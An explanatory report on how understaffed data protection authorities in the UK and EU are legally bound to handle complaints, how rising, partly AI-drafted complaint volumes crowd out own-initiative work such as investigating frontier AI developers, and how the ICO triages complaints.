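# How under-resourced regulators decide when to take up frontier AI

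## What regulators must take up and what they may choose

A data protection authority is the independent public body that enforces data protection law in a country or region. The UK has the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Ireland the Data Protection Commission (DPC) and Italy the Garante. Germany divides most of the work among its federal states, so Hesse, for example, has its own commissioner. EU authorities apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. The UK kept its own version, the UK GDPR, when it left the EU.

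The regulation covers personal data, which means any information about an identified or identifiable person. That person is the data subject, and the organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the controller. "Processing" has a very broad meaning that includes collecting, storing, consulting, sharing and deleting data.

Article 57 of the GDPR requires data protection authorities to monitor and enforce the rules, handle complaints, carry out investigations, advise governments and parliaments on draft laws, explain rights to the public, and cooperate with their counterparts in other countries. Article 58 lets them order a company to hand over information and, once they find an infringement, issue a reprimand, order changes, ban the processing temporarily or permanently, or impose a fine. Few authorities have the staff to do every required task thoroughly. What they do first depends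 a good deal on which tasks someone can force them to do, and the law treats complaints very differently from the other tasks in this respect.

### Why chatbots fall within the remit

Although the GDPR has no chapter on chatbots, it gives data protection authorities jurisdiction wherever an organisation processes personal data. The companies behind frontier AI (the most capable current general-purpose models, and the chatbots and agents that run on them) process personal data at several stages.

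The earliest stage is training, for which developers use enormous collections of text and images, much of it from the open web and full of names, biographies, forum posts and photographs. Every use of personal data needs a legal ground, and for web data developers usually rely on "legitimate interests". In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) restated the three conditions for that ground, all of which must be met. The company must pursue a legitimate interest, it must need the data for that interest, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh its own. That balance depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect, and someone who described an illness on a forum in 2009 would hardly have expected the post to be used to train a language model. The scale of the processing also counts.

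Users also tell chatbots about their health, marriages and employers, and often disclose things about other people. Developers store these exchanges and may train on them. An agent with access to a mailbox also reads messages from people who never signed up for the service.

False statements about real people raise a separate problem, because Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate. Language models produce plausible text, some of which is untrue. In March 2025 noyb, a data protection campaign group in Vienna, complained to the Norwegian authority on behalf of a man after ChatGPT generated a false claim that he had murdered his children.

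The GDPR gives children extra protection. Under its legitimate interests test, children's interests are especially likely to prevail, and it also sets age limits for a child's own consent to online services.

It is still disputed whether a finished model itself, as opposed to its training data and output, contains personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities coordinate, took the view that the answer depends on the model. A model that helps someone write malware may be dangerous, but it falls outside a data protection authority's remit unless personal data is involved.

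### Complaints, breach reports and own-initiative investigations

A matter can reach an authority because a person complains, because an organisation reports a breach, or because the authority itself decides to look.

A complaint is a person's formal request that the authority look into how an organisation used their personal data. Under Article 77 of the GDPR, anyone who "considers" that the processing of their data infringes the regulation may complain in the country where they live or work, or where the alleged infringement took place. Complaining is free, and the authority must make it easy, for instance by providing an online form.

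Under Article 33, the organisation at fault must report a personal data breach to the authority within 72 hours of discovering it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The report must describe what happened, roughly how many people and records the breach affects, the likely consequences, and what the organisation is doing about it. A breach in this sense is a failure of security, so a chatbot company has to report a leak of its users' chat histories, but normally doesn't have to report that its model invented a criminal record for somebody.

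An own-initiative investigation is one that the authority chooses to open without needing a complaint, perhaps after a newspaper article or a tip.

The same incident can reach a regulator by more than one route. In November 2019 a savings bank in Hesse reported to the state commissioner that an employee had repeatedly looked up a customer's data without permission. The bank did not tell the customer, who found out by chance and complained to the commissioner in July 2020. The bank's report had given the commissioner the facts eight months earlier, but the customer gained a right to an answer only by complaining.

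### What a complaint obliges an authority to do

Article 57(1)(f) of the GDPR requires the authority to handle every complaint, investigate its subject matter "to the extent appropriate", and inform the complainant of progress and outcome within a reasonable period. Most of the authority's flexibility comes from the phrase "to the extent appropriate", which the GDPR does not define. The preamble adds only that the extent should suit the specific case and that the courts may review it.

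Under Article 78, a complainant can go to court if the authority does not handle the complaint, or if three months pass without any word on its progress or outcome. Anyone can also challenge in court a legally binding decision that concerns them, which according to the preamble includes the rejection of a complaint. National law may go further. Austria's statute, for example, requires the authority to act on a justified complaint and reject an unfounded one, so it has little room to reply vaguely.

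Article 57(4) lets an authority charge a reasonable fee or refuse to act when a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", but the authority must prove that it is.

Between 2020 and 2025, the CJEU settled much of what these provisions left open. The first case arose from a complaint by Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded noyb, about Facebook's transfers of his data to the United States. In the judgment known as Schrems II, the CJEU (2020) held that an authority must handle a complaint "with all due diligence" and must act if it finds that someone's data lacks adequate protection, whatever the reason. The authority may choose the measure, but the facts can leave it almost no choice. It must suspend or ban the transfers if the standard contract clauses cannot protect the data abroad, nothing else would, and the company has not stopped the transfers itself. Due diligence is a demanding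 standard for how well an authority handles a complaint, but it does not specify how many working hours to spend on one.

The SCHUFA case depended on the legal status of a complaint. Two people in Hesse had come through insolvency proceedings. The official register removed their entries after six months, but SCHUFA kept the same information for three years under an industry code that the competent authority had approved. The two complained to the Hessian commissioner, who found the practice lawful, and they sued the commissioner. The commissioner argued that a complaint works like a petition, so a court could check only whether the office had looked into the matter and replied.

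The CJEU disagreed, holding that a decision on a complaint is open to full judicial review, so a court may examine every relevant question of fact and law. The judges argued that an authority with such wide powers could not be subject to only light review, and that court review did not threaten its independence. They left the authority some discretion over remedies. A court can decide whether the authority stayed within the limits of that discretion, but cannot replace its choice of remedy with one the court prefers.

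noyb wrote in *CJEU landmark rulings on “credit ranking” and review of DPAs* that authorities in several countries had treated complaints as petitions before the rulings, and that more than 99% of complaints in Ireland went unprocessed. The Irish figure deserves some caution because bringing such complaints is noyb's work. The claim about petitions is better supported, since the Hessian commissioner had argued in court that complaints should be treated that way.

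The next ruling came from the savings bank customer's case. The bank told the commissioner that it had disciplined the employee and that she had confirmed in writing that she had neither copied the data nor passed it on. The commissioner took no action against the bank. The customer wanted a fine and argued that an authority that finds a breach must use one of its corrective powers. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-768/21 Land Hessen* (2024), reprinted by the Council of the European Union. It held that complainants have no right to have a company fined, and that an authority may leave its corrective powers unused where using them would not be appropriate, necessary or proportionate.

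The judges expected an authority to refrain from corrective action only "exceptionally". Their example was a company that already had sound safeguards, acted as soon as it learned of the breach, ended it, and made sure it would not recur. Even then, inaction must not undermine strong enforcement of the rules. The authority must take a corrective measure where one is appropriate, necessary and proportionate to fix the problem. The ruling also concerns what an authority does after an investigation, so it does not excuse an overworked authority from investigating.

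### Too many complaints from one person

An authority short of staff might hope to refuse some complaints as "excessive", as the Austrian authority did. A man identified in court papers as F R had sent it 77 similar complaints against different companies in about 20 months, and he regularly telephoned to add facts and make further requests. In February 2020 he complained that another company had not answered his request for access to his data within a month. The authority refused to act, citing the number of his complaints. An Austrian court annulled the refusal, and the authority appealed.

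In the CJEU's *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v F R* (2025), the judges agreed with the authority that Article 57(4) applies to complaints, but held that numbers alone never make complaints excessive. The authority must show abusive intention on the facts of the case. If 77 companies ignore someone's access requests, that person has 77 grounds for complaint, and a numerical cap would punish them for the companies' conduct. A large number can still be evidence of abuse, and the judges gave the example of a person who floods an authority with complaints about companies they have no real connection with, in order to paralyse it. In such a case the authority may either charge a fee or refuse to act, provided it gives reasons and the choice is proportionate.

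The judgment's passage on resources matters most for a small regulator. The Austrian authority had in effect argued that one busy complainant was taking time away from everyone else. The CJEU answered that the GDPR obliges member states to give their authorities enough resources to process all complaints, and to increase those resources if people complain more. The authority therefore could not refuse complaints because of its workload. This is legally coherent, but the authority must answer complaints even when the government underfunds it, and a judgment against the authority does not make the government pay for more staff.

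In March 2026, the CJEU accepted that a company may refuse even a person's first access request as excessive if it is abusive, according to *First request for access may be rejected as abusive under GDPR*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The ruling interprets the rule for companies in Article 12(5), whose wording closely matches Article 57(4). Authorities may well try to apply the same argument to a first complaint.

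### The British reading

The UK GDPR uses the same words about complaints, but British judges have read them more loosely. Ben Delo asked Wise Payments, where he had an account, for his personal data. Wise withheld much of it, claiming an exemption. Delo complained to the ICO, which read the correspondence, told him that Wise had probably complied with the law, and closed the matter. Delo sued Wise and got the data. He also asked the courts to rule that the ICO had to decide every complaint on its merits.

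Delo lost in both the High Court and the Court of Appeal. Local Government Lawyer's *Information Commissioner not obliged to investigate and reach final conclusion* reports that the High Court judge described the ICO's resources as "presently stretched to the limit" and thought a win for Delo would have had "huge ramifications". The Court of Appeal heard the case, *King (on the application of Ben Peter Delo) v The Information Commissioner* (2023), even though Delo already had his data, because the answer mattered to data subjects generally.

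Jones (2024), a barrister's commentary on *Delo*, sets out the court's reasoning. Lord Justice Warby found no mention in Articles 57, 77 or 78 of deciding a complaint on its merits. The ICO must deal with every complaint, investigate it as far as is appropriate, and reach "some form of 'outcome'". That outcome can be a view that the company has likely complied or a decision to look no further. Delo's lawyers relied on *Schrems II*, but the judge warned against stretching that ruling, which concerned a different issue. The court also thought that, in deciding how to use its resources, the ICO could legitimately consider the likely result of more work and whether the complainant could sue the company instead.

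Delo came out two months before the SCHUFA judgment, and British courts do not have to follow EU rulings from after 2020, so the two lines of case law can diverge. It is hard to say how far they differ, because EU authorities also have discretion, and complainants in the EU have no more right than those in Britain to have a fine imposed. The clearest difference is over resources. British judges let a regulator consider staff shortages when deciding how deeply to investigate. The CJEU held in F R that a staff shortage does not justify refusing a complaint, but it was interpreting "excessive" in Article 57(4) and did not rule on "to the extent appropriate". An EU authority could still argue that its workload made a limited investigation appropriate, though F R makes that argument harder.

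British complainants also have a narrower route to court. Under section 166 of the Data Protection Act 2018, a tribunal can order the ICO to take appropriate steps on a complaint, or to report on its progress or outcome, but it cannot correct the ICO's decision on the complaint. A complainant who wants to challenge that decision needs judicial review in the High Court, where the judge asks whether the ICO acted lawfully and rationally.

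In the Upper Tribunal case *Dr Michael Guy Smith v Information Commissioner* (2025), Smith had complained about the ICO's own handling of his files, and the ICO had overlooked one of his emails entirely. The tribunal could have ordered a reply to that email if he had asked for one, but he lost because he challenged the substance of the ICO's decision instead. The judgment also confirms that a tribunal decides for itself what steps are appropriate, while giving weight to the regulator's priorities and limited resources.

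The ICO has built its practice on this case law. In a consultation on complaint handling, the ICO (2025) wrote that it must consider every complaint but has broad discretion over whether, and how far, to investigate. It receives more than 42,000 complaints a year and plans to use that discretion more systematically, with published criteria. The accompanying draft impact assessment, the ICO's *Data protection complaint handling approach* (2025), describes a range from an officer reading what the complainant sent in to extensive correspondence with both sides.

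### Who can sue, and over what

All of these cases began with a complaint. If an authority instead reads about a new chatbot, suspects that its developer trained it unlawfully, and decides not to investigate, Article 78 gives people little basis for challenging that choice. Only a person who has complained can sue over inaction. Suing over a decision requires a legally binding decision that concerns the person suing, and a choice not to open an investigation is usually an internal matter that concerns no one in particular. The duty in Article 57(1)(a) to monitor and enforce the GDPR is formally as binding as the duty to handle complaints, but no one is obviously entitled to sue over it. The European Commission can take a member state to court over a systematic failure to apply EU law, but that remedy is slow, is directed at a government, and is unlikely to get an individual AI investigation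 opened.

A developer can challenge a ban or a fine in court, and the CJEU made clear in the SCHUFA judgment that full judicial review covers corrective measures as well as rejections of complaints. A small authority therefore risks a lawsuit if it neglects a complaint, and a lawsuit from a better-funded opponent if it acts against a large AI company. If nobody has complained, the authority faces almost no legal risk in leaving the company alone.

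The best evidence that this matters in practice comes from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which held 70 interviews with staff of data protection authorities in all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023. FRA's *GDPR in practice* (2024) reports that most interviewees felt bound to respond to every complaint but lacked the time and people to do it. Many authorities put complaints ahead of other tasks, such as advising on draft laws and raising awareness. Some said they could not open investigations on their own initiative into processing that might put people at risk. Interviewees also described a growing number of court challenges to their decisions and delays, and said these were expensive to defend.

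People who run underfunded offices have a strong incentive to say so, and FRA did not count cases or measure hours. But it had found the same shortage in 2010 and 2014, and the accounts come from across the EU. The interviews don't establish why an authority puts complaints first. It may fear the courts, or its staff may think that a person with a grievance should come before a project they chose themselves. The interviews also took place before the SCHUFA and F R judgments, both of which made it riskier to neglect a complaint.

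Complaints are also an important way for authorities to learn about infringements, as the CJEU pointed out in F R. An authority that ignored them to concentrate on frontier AI would know less about what AI companies do to people.

### How far a complaint can force an AI case

The obvious way around the asymmetry is to complain about AI, because a complaint obliges the regulator to handle a matter it could otherwise have left alone. Campaign groups know this. Article 57(1)(f) expressly covers complaints from organisations under Article 80, which allows a non-profit body to act for a person who has given it a mandate, and allows member states to let such bodies complain without one. noyb used the mandate route in April 2024, when it complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date,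 or block it without blocking everything else about the person. The authority must handle such a complaint, update the complainant within three months, and reach an outcome that a court can review.

Complaints can miss problems with frontier AI. A complaint has to concern data about a particular person, so a general worry about children and companion chatbots has no natural complainant until a parent comes forward, and a model still in training has none either. People also need to know that something happened to their data. The bank customer in Hesse learned of a few unauthorised look-ups only by accident, and very few people can tell whether a training set includes their old posts.

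Access requests help a little here. Anyone can ask a developer what data it holds about them, and can complain if it does not reply. After F R, a campaigner who did this with every major AI company would not be acting excessively merely because of the number of complaints. The campaigner's purpose might still be a problem, because the CJEU described abuse as complaining for reasons unconnected with protecting one's own rights. A person who wants their data out of a model and also wants a test case has both kinds of reason. Nothing in the judgment suggests that also wanting a test case makes a complaint abusive, but developers and authorities can now try to argue that it does.

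Even a successful complaint may lead to a narrow result. An authority can investigate one false sentence about one man and close the file once the developer filters his name out of the chatbot's answers. Citing the Land Hessen ruling, it would say that the company had put the matter right. The complainant could reply that the same model will invent something about the next person, and that the ruling excuses inaction only where the company has made sure the breach will not recur. The outcome of quite a few AI complaints could depend on whether "the breach" means the false sentence or the defect that produced it. If the company has its European headquarters in another member state, the complaint also passes to the authority there, which works under deadlines set by a separate EU regulation.

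Complainants have poorer prospects in Britain. Jim Killock, who runs the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, and the academic Michael Veale made a systemic complaint to the ICO about the online advertising industry, of the kind someone might bring about AI. The ICO did some work, closed the complaint, and continued a separate investigation of the same subject. According to the Upper Tribunal in Smith, its predecessors treated the closure as a valid outcome and refused to reopen the complaint. In another case heard at the same time, the ICO had misapplied its own policy and declined to engage with a complaint at all, and the tribunal ordered it to investigate. A British regulator that makes some enquiries into an AI complaint and then stops is therefore fairly safe from being ordered to do more.

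An EU authority has the least discretion when the infringement continues and affects the complainant personally, as when a company keeps training on someone's data after a valid objection or a chatbot keeps repeating the same falsehood. These cases are very different from that of a bank that has already dealt with the problem by disciplining one employee. If only an order would stop the infringement, the authority must issue one. If it doesn't, the complainant can ask a court to check whether it should have.

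## Staff, budgets and the growing queue of complaints

Authorities assign staff to complaints first because complainants can go to court. The staff time left for other work depends on how many people the authority employs, how many complaints arrive and how long each one takes. Staff numbers and complaint totals are fairly easy to find, but reliable figures for the hours spent on each complaint are not, which makes the staff shortage harder to measure than it appears.

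### What the staff say

FRA's interviews, which showed complaints crowding out other tasks, remain the broadest account from inside the authorities. At most authorities, FRA spoke separately to the head, an official in charge of international cooperation, and an official in charge of complaints, investigations or penalties. This was sensible because the official handling complaints may see the problem differently from the head, who negotiates the budget.

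Nearly all interviewees told FRA that the GDPR had greatly increased their workload, although governments had also raised budgets and staffing when it took effect. Many complaints were minor, and some were petty or repetitive. Authorities coped by grouping similar complaints, using templates and standard replies, and automating parts of the work, but they did little to share these methods with one another.

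Several interviewees also had trouble finding people with both legal and technical knowledge, because private companies wanted the same people. In some countries the authority has to recruit through general civil service competitions, which tend to attract generalists, and then train them on the job. Several said that authorities were mostly unprepared to understand and supervise new technologies such as AI. The interviews ended about seven months after ChatGPT came out, so they provide little evidence about the present wave of chatbots.

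The European Commission's 2024 review of the GDPR, as summarised by the trade news site PPC Land, found that staff numbers grew at all but two data protection authorities between 2020 and 2024, and by more than 25% in 14 member states. The authorities still reported having too few people and, above all, too little specialist knowledge of new technologies. Together they received more than 100,000 complaints a year. In most countries, then, both staff and workload were already growing before the recent surge in complaints.

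### Four authorities in figures

The table below gives the latest full-year figures for four authorities. The British figures cover the year to March 2026 and come from the ICO's *Performance overview* and *Performance and Impact Report Q4 2025/26*. The others cover 2025. Ireland's come from the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and Austria's come from eh.at's *Data Protection Supervision 2025*, a law firm's summary of the authority's own report. Those for the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees only EU institutions, come from its *2025 Annual Activity Report* (2026).

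| Authority | Staff | Yearly budget | Complaints, year before | Complaints, latest year | Closed, latest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK (ICO) | 1,050 | about £115m | 42,315 | 76,743 | about 61,200 |
| Ireland (DPC) | 295 | €29.1m | about 2,670 | 3,385 | 2,569 |
| Austria | 58 | €6.1m | 3,019 | 5,300 | 3,403 |
| EDPS | 144 | €27.0m | 108 | 133 | 79 |

The British budget is an estimate based on the ICO's £5.5 million surplus, which the ICO puts at 4.9%. The British staff figure is in full-time equivalents, and the EDPS figures include the EDPB secretariat's staff and budget.

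None of the four regulators closed as many complaints as it received. There were about 91 complaints per staff member in Austria, 73 in the UK, 11 in Ireland and fewer than one at the EDPS, but these figures are hard to compare because the offices do different jobs. The UK's ICO also deals with freedom of information, Ireland's DPC leads EU cases against the large technology companies based there, and the EDPS spends much of its time advising on draft EU laws.

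The offices also count different things. The DPC logged 16,160 new "cases" in 2025, 45% more than in 2024, but a case can be a request for advice. Only 3,385 cases went on to complaint handling, a rise of 27%. In their foreword to the same annual report, however, the commissioners describe a 45% increase in "complaints". The number of cases is the better guide to workload, because someone has to read and answer each one, but the number that went on to complaint handling is closer to the number of people with a grievance that the GDPR covers.

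The DPC fell behind on either count. It concluded about 4,400 fewer cases than it received, compared with a gap of under 600 the year before. About two-thirds of the complaints it concluded in 2025 dated from earlier years. According to Brennan (2026), in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*, only about a quarter of its staff handle complaints directly, which comes to some 74 people.

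The DPC's budget for 2025 was about €1 million higher than for 2024, and it has since asked for a further €10 million. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025) reports that the DPC compared its 280 staff at the time with the 270 people and €55 million the European Commission had for just one law, the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms in the EU. The DPC had an incentive to choose a comparison that favoured its request, but it does have to supervise many of the same companies with about half the Commission's €55 million.

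Austria's data protection authority is in a worse position. Complaints more than doubled in two years, from 2,389 in 2023, while the authority expects its budget to fall to €5.9 million in 2026. It had 53 employees and 19 administrative interns in 2024, according to *Budget cuts incapacitate Austrian DPA* (2025) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, two of which have complained to the European Commission about the cuts. The interns have to leave after 12 months, so the authority loses the people it has trained, and since July 2025 it has been unable to replace most of them. Neglecting complaints also carries a legal risk, as court complaints about the authority's failure to act rose from 56 in 2024 to 108 in 2025.

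The EDPS had 180 admissible complaints open at the end of 2025, more than two years' work at its current pace. It asked for 26 more posts for 2026 and got 12, five of them for the EDPB, plus five contract staff. Yet it left 7.5% of its 2025 budget unspent, partly because posts stayed vacant. The ICO finished the year with a £5.5 million surplus, mostly because fees and the share of fines it may keep brought in more than it expected. In 2024/25 it had been unable to recruit for vacancies. More money would presumably help both offices, but they would still need time to recruit and train staff.

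Complaints have also risen at other offices. In Hesse they rose 58% to 6,070 in 2025, while the commissioner's staff has not grown for years, according to heise online's *State data protection officers report record complaints and data breaches*. In Baden-Württemberg they rose more than 90%, to 7,673. Luxembourg's authority received 40% more complaints, according to Tageblatt's *Zahl der Beschwerden bei Datenschutzkommission stark angestiegen* (2026). Outside both the EU and the UK, Jersey's very small authority received 135 complaints and inquiries, up from 86, according to Bailey (2026), in *Public authorities account for a third of data watchdog cases*. For an office of that size, 49 more could take up a noticeable part of the year.

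### How much of the rise comes from AI

Many regulators blame chatbots for the rise in complaints. Paul McDonagh-Forde, the DPC's attaché in Brussels, told a conference in May 2026 that contacts in the first months of the year were 60% above 2024 levels. The Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* reports that authorities across Europe see the same trend, and that much of it comes from people using language models to draft complaints. The EDPB was more cautious in July 2026, naming AI as one of several reasons for the growing number and complexity of complaints.

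AI could raise the number of complaints in several ways. A chatbot can write the complaint, so someone whose former employer ignores a request for their file no longer needs to know which article of the GDPR applies. People can also learn from a chatbot that a free complaints office exists. And AI products give people new things to complain about, such as false statements in a chatbot's answers. Only this last kind of complaint necessarily gives an authority information about an AI developer, because a complaint written with ChatGPT may be about something unrelated, such as a neighbour's camera.

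The evidence on AI drafting is mostly the impressions of people who read complaints as part of their job. The Austrian authority says it recognises AI-written complaints by their length and their references to specific GDPR provisions. These are reasonable clues, but lawyers' letters also have both features, and the clues would miss a short complaint that a chatbot only tidied up. The DPC's annual report describes the practice but doesn't give the number of AI-written complaints. The DPC also warns that AI tools often produce inaccurate or invalid complaints, which take longer to handle. If so, the extra work is greater than the number of complaints suggests.

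Complaints to the EDPS that fell outside its remit, typically about private companies or national authorities, rose from 555 to 2,725 in a year. Pisonero Hernández's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints* gives 2,725 as the total received, but that figure excludes the 133 admissible complaints, which rose by only 23%. The EDPS's activity report said the increase in complaints outside its remit "appears to be linked, in part" to AI tools that misdirect people. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) drops both "appears" and "in part", and puts the rise at almost 500%, when it was about 390%.

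Misdirection could plausibly explain why so many people write to the wrong office, though these misdirected complaints had already risen by 60% in 2024, from 347. The EDPS still has to read and answer each one. But the figure is very little evidence of whether more people have a real grievance against an EU institution, and it should not be used to measure AI-drafted complaints in general.

Complaints to the European Ombudsman also rose, by 54% from 2,264 to 3,490. The Ombudsman believes this was partly because AI tools suggest the office to people looking for help. According to The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads*, complainants also used AI to word their complaints to the office, which has 75 staff. Growing knowledge of the GDPR can hardly explain this rise, because the Ombudsman deals with maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman opened only 19% more inquiries,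 much as the EDPS saw a far smaller rise in complaints it could act on than in complaints overall.

Regulators usually offer another explanation, that people know their rights better. The ICO gave this as the reason for its growing caseload in August 2025, when it forecast about 55,000 complaints for the year. It received 40% more than it forecast. Its own surveys found that public awareness of data rights was 16% in both 2024/25 and 2025/26, so awareness is a poor explanation for an 81% rise in complaints between those years. A combined measure of awareness of the ICO and confidence in it did rise, from 26% to 29%.

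While complaints to the ICO rose by 81%, the number of telephone calls it answered fell by 11% and live chats by 16%. People may have been asking a chatbot for the advice they used to get from the ICO's helpline, and getting a complaint that was ready to send. This is only a guess, since callers may have moved to other channels for different reasons, but it fits the timing.

The increase in Hesse is harder to attribute to chatbots alone. Complaints there about credit bureaus, which collect information on people's creditworthiness, more than tripled from 503 to 1,613, accounting for about half of the state's total increase. Excluding them, complaints in Hesse rose by about a third instead of 58%. Something specific to credit bureaus may have caused the jump, and Hesse is where people complain about SCHUFA, the credit bureau in the 2023 court case. Chatbots may still have written many of those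 complaints, but a general letter-writing tool does not by itself explain why one industry drew so many.

Reports of data breaches also rose, by 40% in both the UK and Austria. AI-written complaints can't explain this increase, because organisations have to file the reports themselves. More breaches probably lead to more complaints. The ICO also found that a longer queue created extra work, with more requests to speed up cases and more complaints about the wait.

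AI probably explains a good part of the rise. It is hard to think of another cause that would have reached Vienna, Stuttgart, Dublin and the UK in the same year, under different laws and with different local disputes. But none of these authorities has published a figure for AI's share, and "in large part" remains a judgement by people who are short of staff. Authorities could start by asking on the online complaint form whether the person used AI to find the office or write the text. They could also compare outcomes. If AI-assisted complaints succeed about as often as others, the tools are helping people with real problems who used to give up.

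### Working through the ICO's queue

The ICO began the 2025/26 financial year with 15,810 open complaints and received another 76,743. At the end of March 2026, 31,321 were still open, so it had closed about 61,200 over the year, or 5,100 a month. At that rate, it would need about six months to clear the queue even if no new complaints arrived.

In 2024/25, the ICO started with 9,168 open complaints, received 42,315 and ended with 15,810 open, so by the same calculation it closed about 35,700. It closed some 70% more in 2025/26, but the queue still doubled, growing by about 15,500 complaints compared with about 6,600 the year before.

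A later ICO report gives the opening figure as 16,454 instead of 15,810. Using the later figure changes the results very little, with closures at about 61,900 and the queue at about six months.

The yearly average doesn't show a recent improvement. The ICO received 22,680 complaints in the first three months of 2026, more than in any previous quarter, but its caseload fell slightly from its peak at the end of 2025, so it must have closed more than 7,560 a month. At that rate, it would clear the existing queue in about four months if no new complaints arrived. In the same quarter, the ICO began changing how it handles complaints, including new rules for sorting them, and it expects a marked improvement in 2026/27.

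Complainants still face long waits. The ICO aims to answer 80% of complaints within 90 days but managed only 23.2% in that quarter. The average open complaint was 124 days old, up from 74 a year earlier, though only 0.2% had been open for more than a year.

The ICO closed some 70% more complaints while its total staff grew by only 4%, from 1,011 to 1,050. It may have moved people from other work, automated some steps, or spent less time on each complaint, but the published totals do not show which. A closed complaint may also have had little investigation. In 2024/25, two-thirds of closed complaints ended with advice and no further action, sometimes because the person had come to the ICO too early or because it saw no infringement. British law allows the ICO to close complaints this way, as the *Delo* case showed. But a regulator that spends less time on each complaint is less likely to notice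 when ten of them describe the same fault in a chatbot.

The ICO has a queue of freedom of information cases as well as personal data complaints. Its freedom of information team, which reviews public bodies' refusals to release documents, now takes more than nine months just to assign a non-priority case. Extra government money paid for some temporary staff in 2025/26, but recruiting and training them took so long that they helped for only about three months before the money ran out.

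### How complaints crowd out chosen work

A moderate rise in complaints can sharply reduce the time a regulator has for other work. Suppose an authority has 150,000 staff hours a year, from about 100 people working 1,500 hours each. If it receives 30,000 complaints a year and each takes four hours, complaints use 120,000 hours. That leaves 30,000 hours for work the authority chooses, such as investigating an AI developer.

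The next year, the regulator receives 25% more complaints, bringing the total to 37,500. At four hours each, they take up all 150,000 staff hours. This leaves no time for work the regulator chooses for itself, although nobody has cut the budget or decided that AI matters less. Complaints already used four-fifths of the hours, so each 1% increase in complaints removed 4% of the time originally left for chosen work.

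Longer complaints have the same effect. If the number stays at 30,000 but ten-page letters written by chatbots raise the average handling time from four hours to five, the authority again has no staff hours left. If complaints increase in both number and length, it is 37,500 hours short.

The authority could cut the average time per complaint to three hours and 12 minutes, which would restore the original 30,000 hours. It could also hire another 20 people, or protect the chosen work and let 7,500 complaints wait. If it lets them wait, it starts the following year with those 7,500 still to do, and in the EU some of the complainants are entitled to sue. Real authorities seem to do a bit of each, which is why their queues grow while some investigations continue.

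The result depends heavily on the share of hours that complaints take at the start. If they took only a quarter, as the Irish staffing figure roughly suggests, 25% more complaints would use up about 8% of the remaining time. The DPC also has to deal with breach reports, requests from other authorities and lawsuits by companies, so less than three-quarters of its staff time is free.

The example also oversimplifies by treating every hour of staff time as interchangeable. Someone who handles disputes about cameras can't easily switch to examining how a company trained its model. This limits what an authority gains when complaints fall, but it can also protect specialist work when they rise. In the same year that complaints outside its remit multiplied, the EDPS recruited technical specialists for a new AI unit, because the AI Act had given it new tasks and the EU had paid for some of them.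 Complaints are most likely to crowd out specialist work where one small group of lawyers does everything.

In February 2025 the EDPS closed investigations into EU institutions' use of Microsoft and Amazon cloud services, citing a related court case, limited resources and competing priorities. It may reopen them. The decision came too early in the year for the 2025 surge to explain it, but it shows that an investigation can end without any finding on whether the institutions broke the law.

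Austria's authority has been more explicit. It now puts complaints first because people have an individual right to an answer, and it expects delays even for these. It has cut back its telephone service and general legal information, and comments on draft laws only where they raise fundamental questions. It will open investigations on its own initiative only where it has a sufficiently concrete suspicion of a serious infringement. The grounds for that suspicion will usually have to come from outside the authority, but a well-documented tip could be enough. EDRi therefore went too far in concluding that the authority would no longer investigate companies on its own initiative at all.

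## How an incoming complaint is sorted

An office that can't look closely at every complaint has to decide which ones get staff time, how much and in what order. Regulators call this triage. The ICO has published both its method and the objections to it, so readers can follow a complaint from arrival to outcome and see where one about a chatbot would probably end up.

### What the ICO used to do

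Until early 2026 the ICO took most complaints in the order they arrived. It said in its 2025 consultation that it had no triage team and no consistent criteria for identifying serious cases. Staff informally flagged some complaints that involved a high risk of harm or had attracted press attention. But a complaint about a fault affecting thousands of people could wait behind hundreds about late replies to access requests because nobody had spotted it. In August 2025 the oldest unassigned complaints were about 24 weeks old, and reaching an outcome then took about another 26 weeks on average.

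Taking people in turn is easy to explain, and no official has to judge whose trouble matters more, but it works badly when the queue keeps growing. The ICO's funding, unlike that of many other complaints bodies, does not rise with the number of complaints, according to the *Executive summary* of its consultation results. Decision Marketing's *Complaints soar but ICO insists 'we won't react to noise'* (2026) reports that John Edwards, then the Information Commissioner, told a conference in February 2026 that increasing resources for complaints as fast as complaints were growing would be neither sustainable nor responsible. The ICO published its new framework the same month.

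### The path of one complaint

Under the ICO's *Data protection framework*, staff first check whether the office can handle the complaint. It must concern how an organisation handled personal information, and it must not belong with another regulator or be solely about customer service. The ICO recommends complaining to the organisation first. Since 19 June 2026, organisations have had a legal duty to acknowledge such complaints within 30 days and respond without undue delay, as Baker McKenzie's *ICO updates data protection complaints framework* explains.

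An officer then decides whether the ICO can give an outcome straight away or should look more closely. The ICO lists eight questions that can favour a closer look and four that can count against one. It doesn't weight or score them, and it describes the list as incomplete. One question, whether the ICO already knows about the problem, is on both lists. Baker McKenzie takes this to mean that a known problem favours a closer look if nobody has dealt with it yet, and counts against one if somebody is dealing with it.

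Harm is the first question on the list. The ICO's *Harm in complaints* sets out three levels, which officers apply using what the complainant has told them:

- Low harm means annoyance, worry or mild distress, usually from something that happened once and had no wider effect.
- Moderate harm is greater and usually lasts longer, or is serious but brief. In one of the ICO's examples, an organisation wrongly records that an employee has a criminal conviction, discloses this to a potential employer, and corrects it within a month.
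- High harm is substantial and ongoing. The ICO's examples include a school that emails a child's medical details to all parents, and a charity whose letter reveals a domestic abuse survivor's new address to the abuser.

If the complaint doesn't seem to need a closer look, the ICO may just record it "for information purposes". Otherwise it goes to a case officer, who weighs the facts and may question both sides. The case officer may still only record the complaint, or may tell the complainant that the organisation seems to have complied, tell the organisation to do more to resolve the matter, or recommend changes to its procedures. The ICO may also take regulatory action, but says it would be disproportionate to do this for every complaint.

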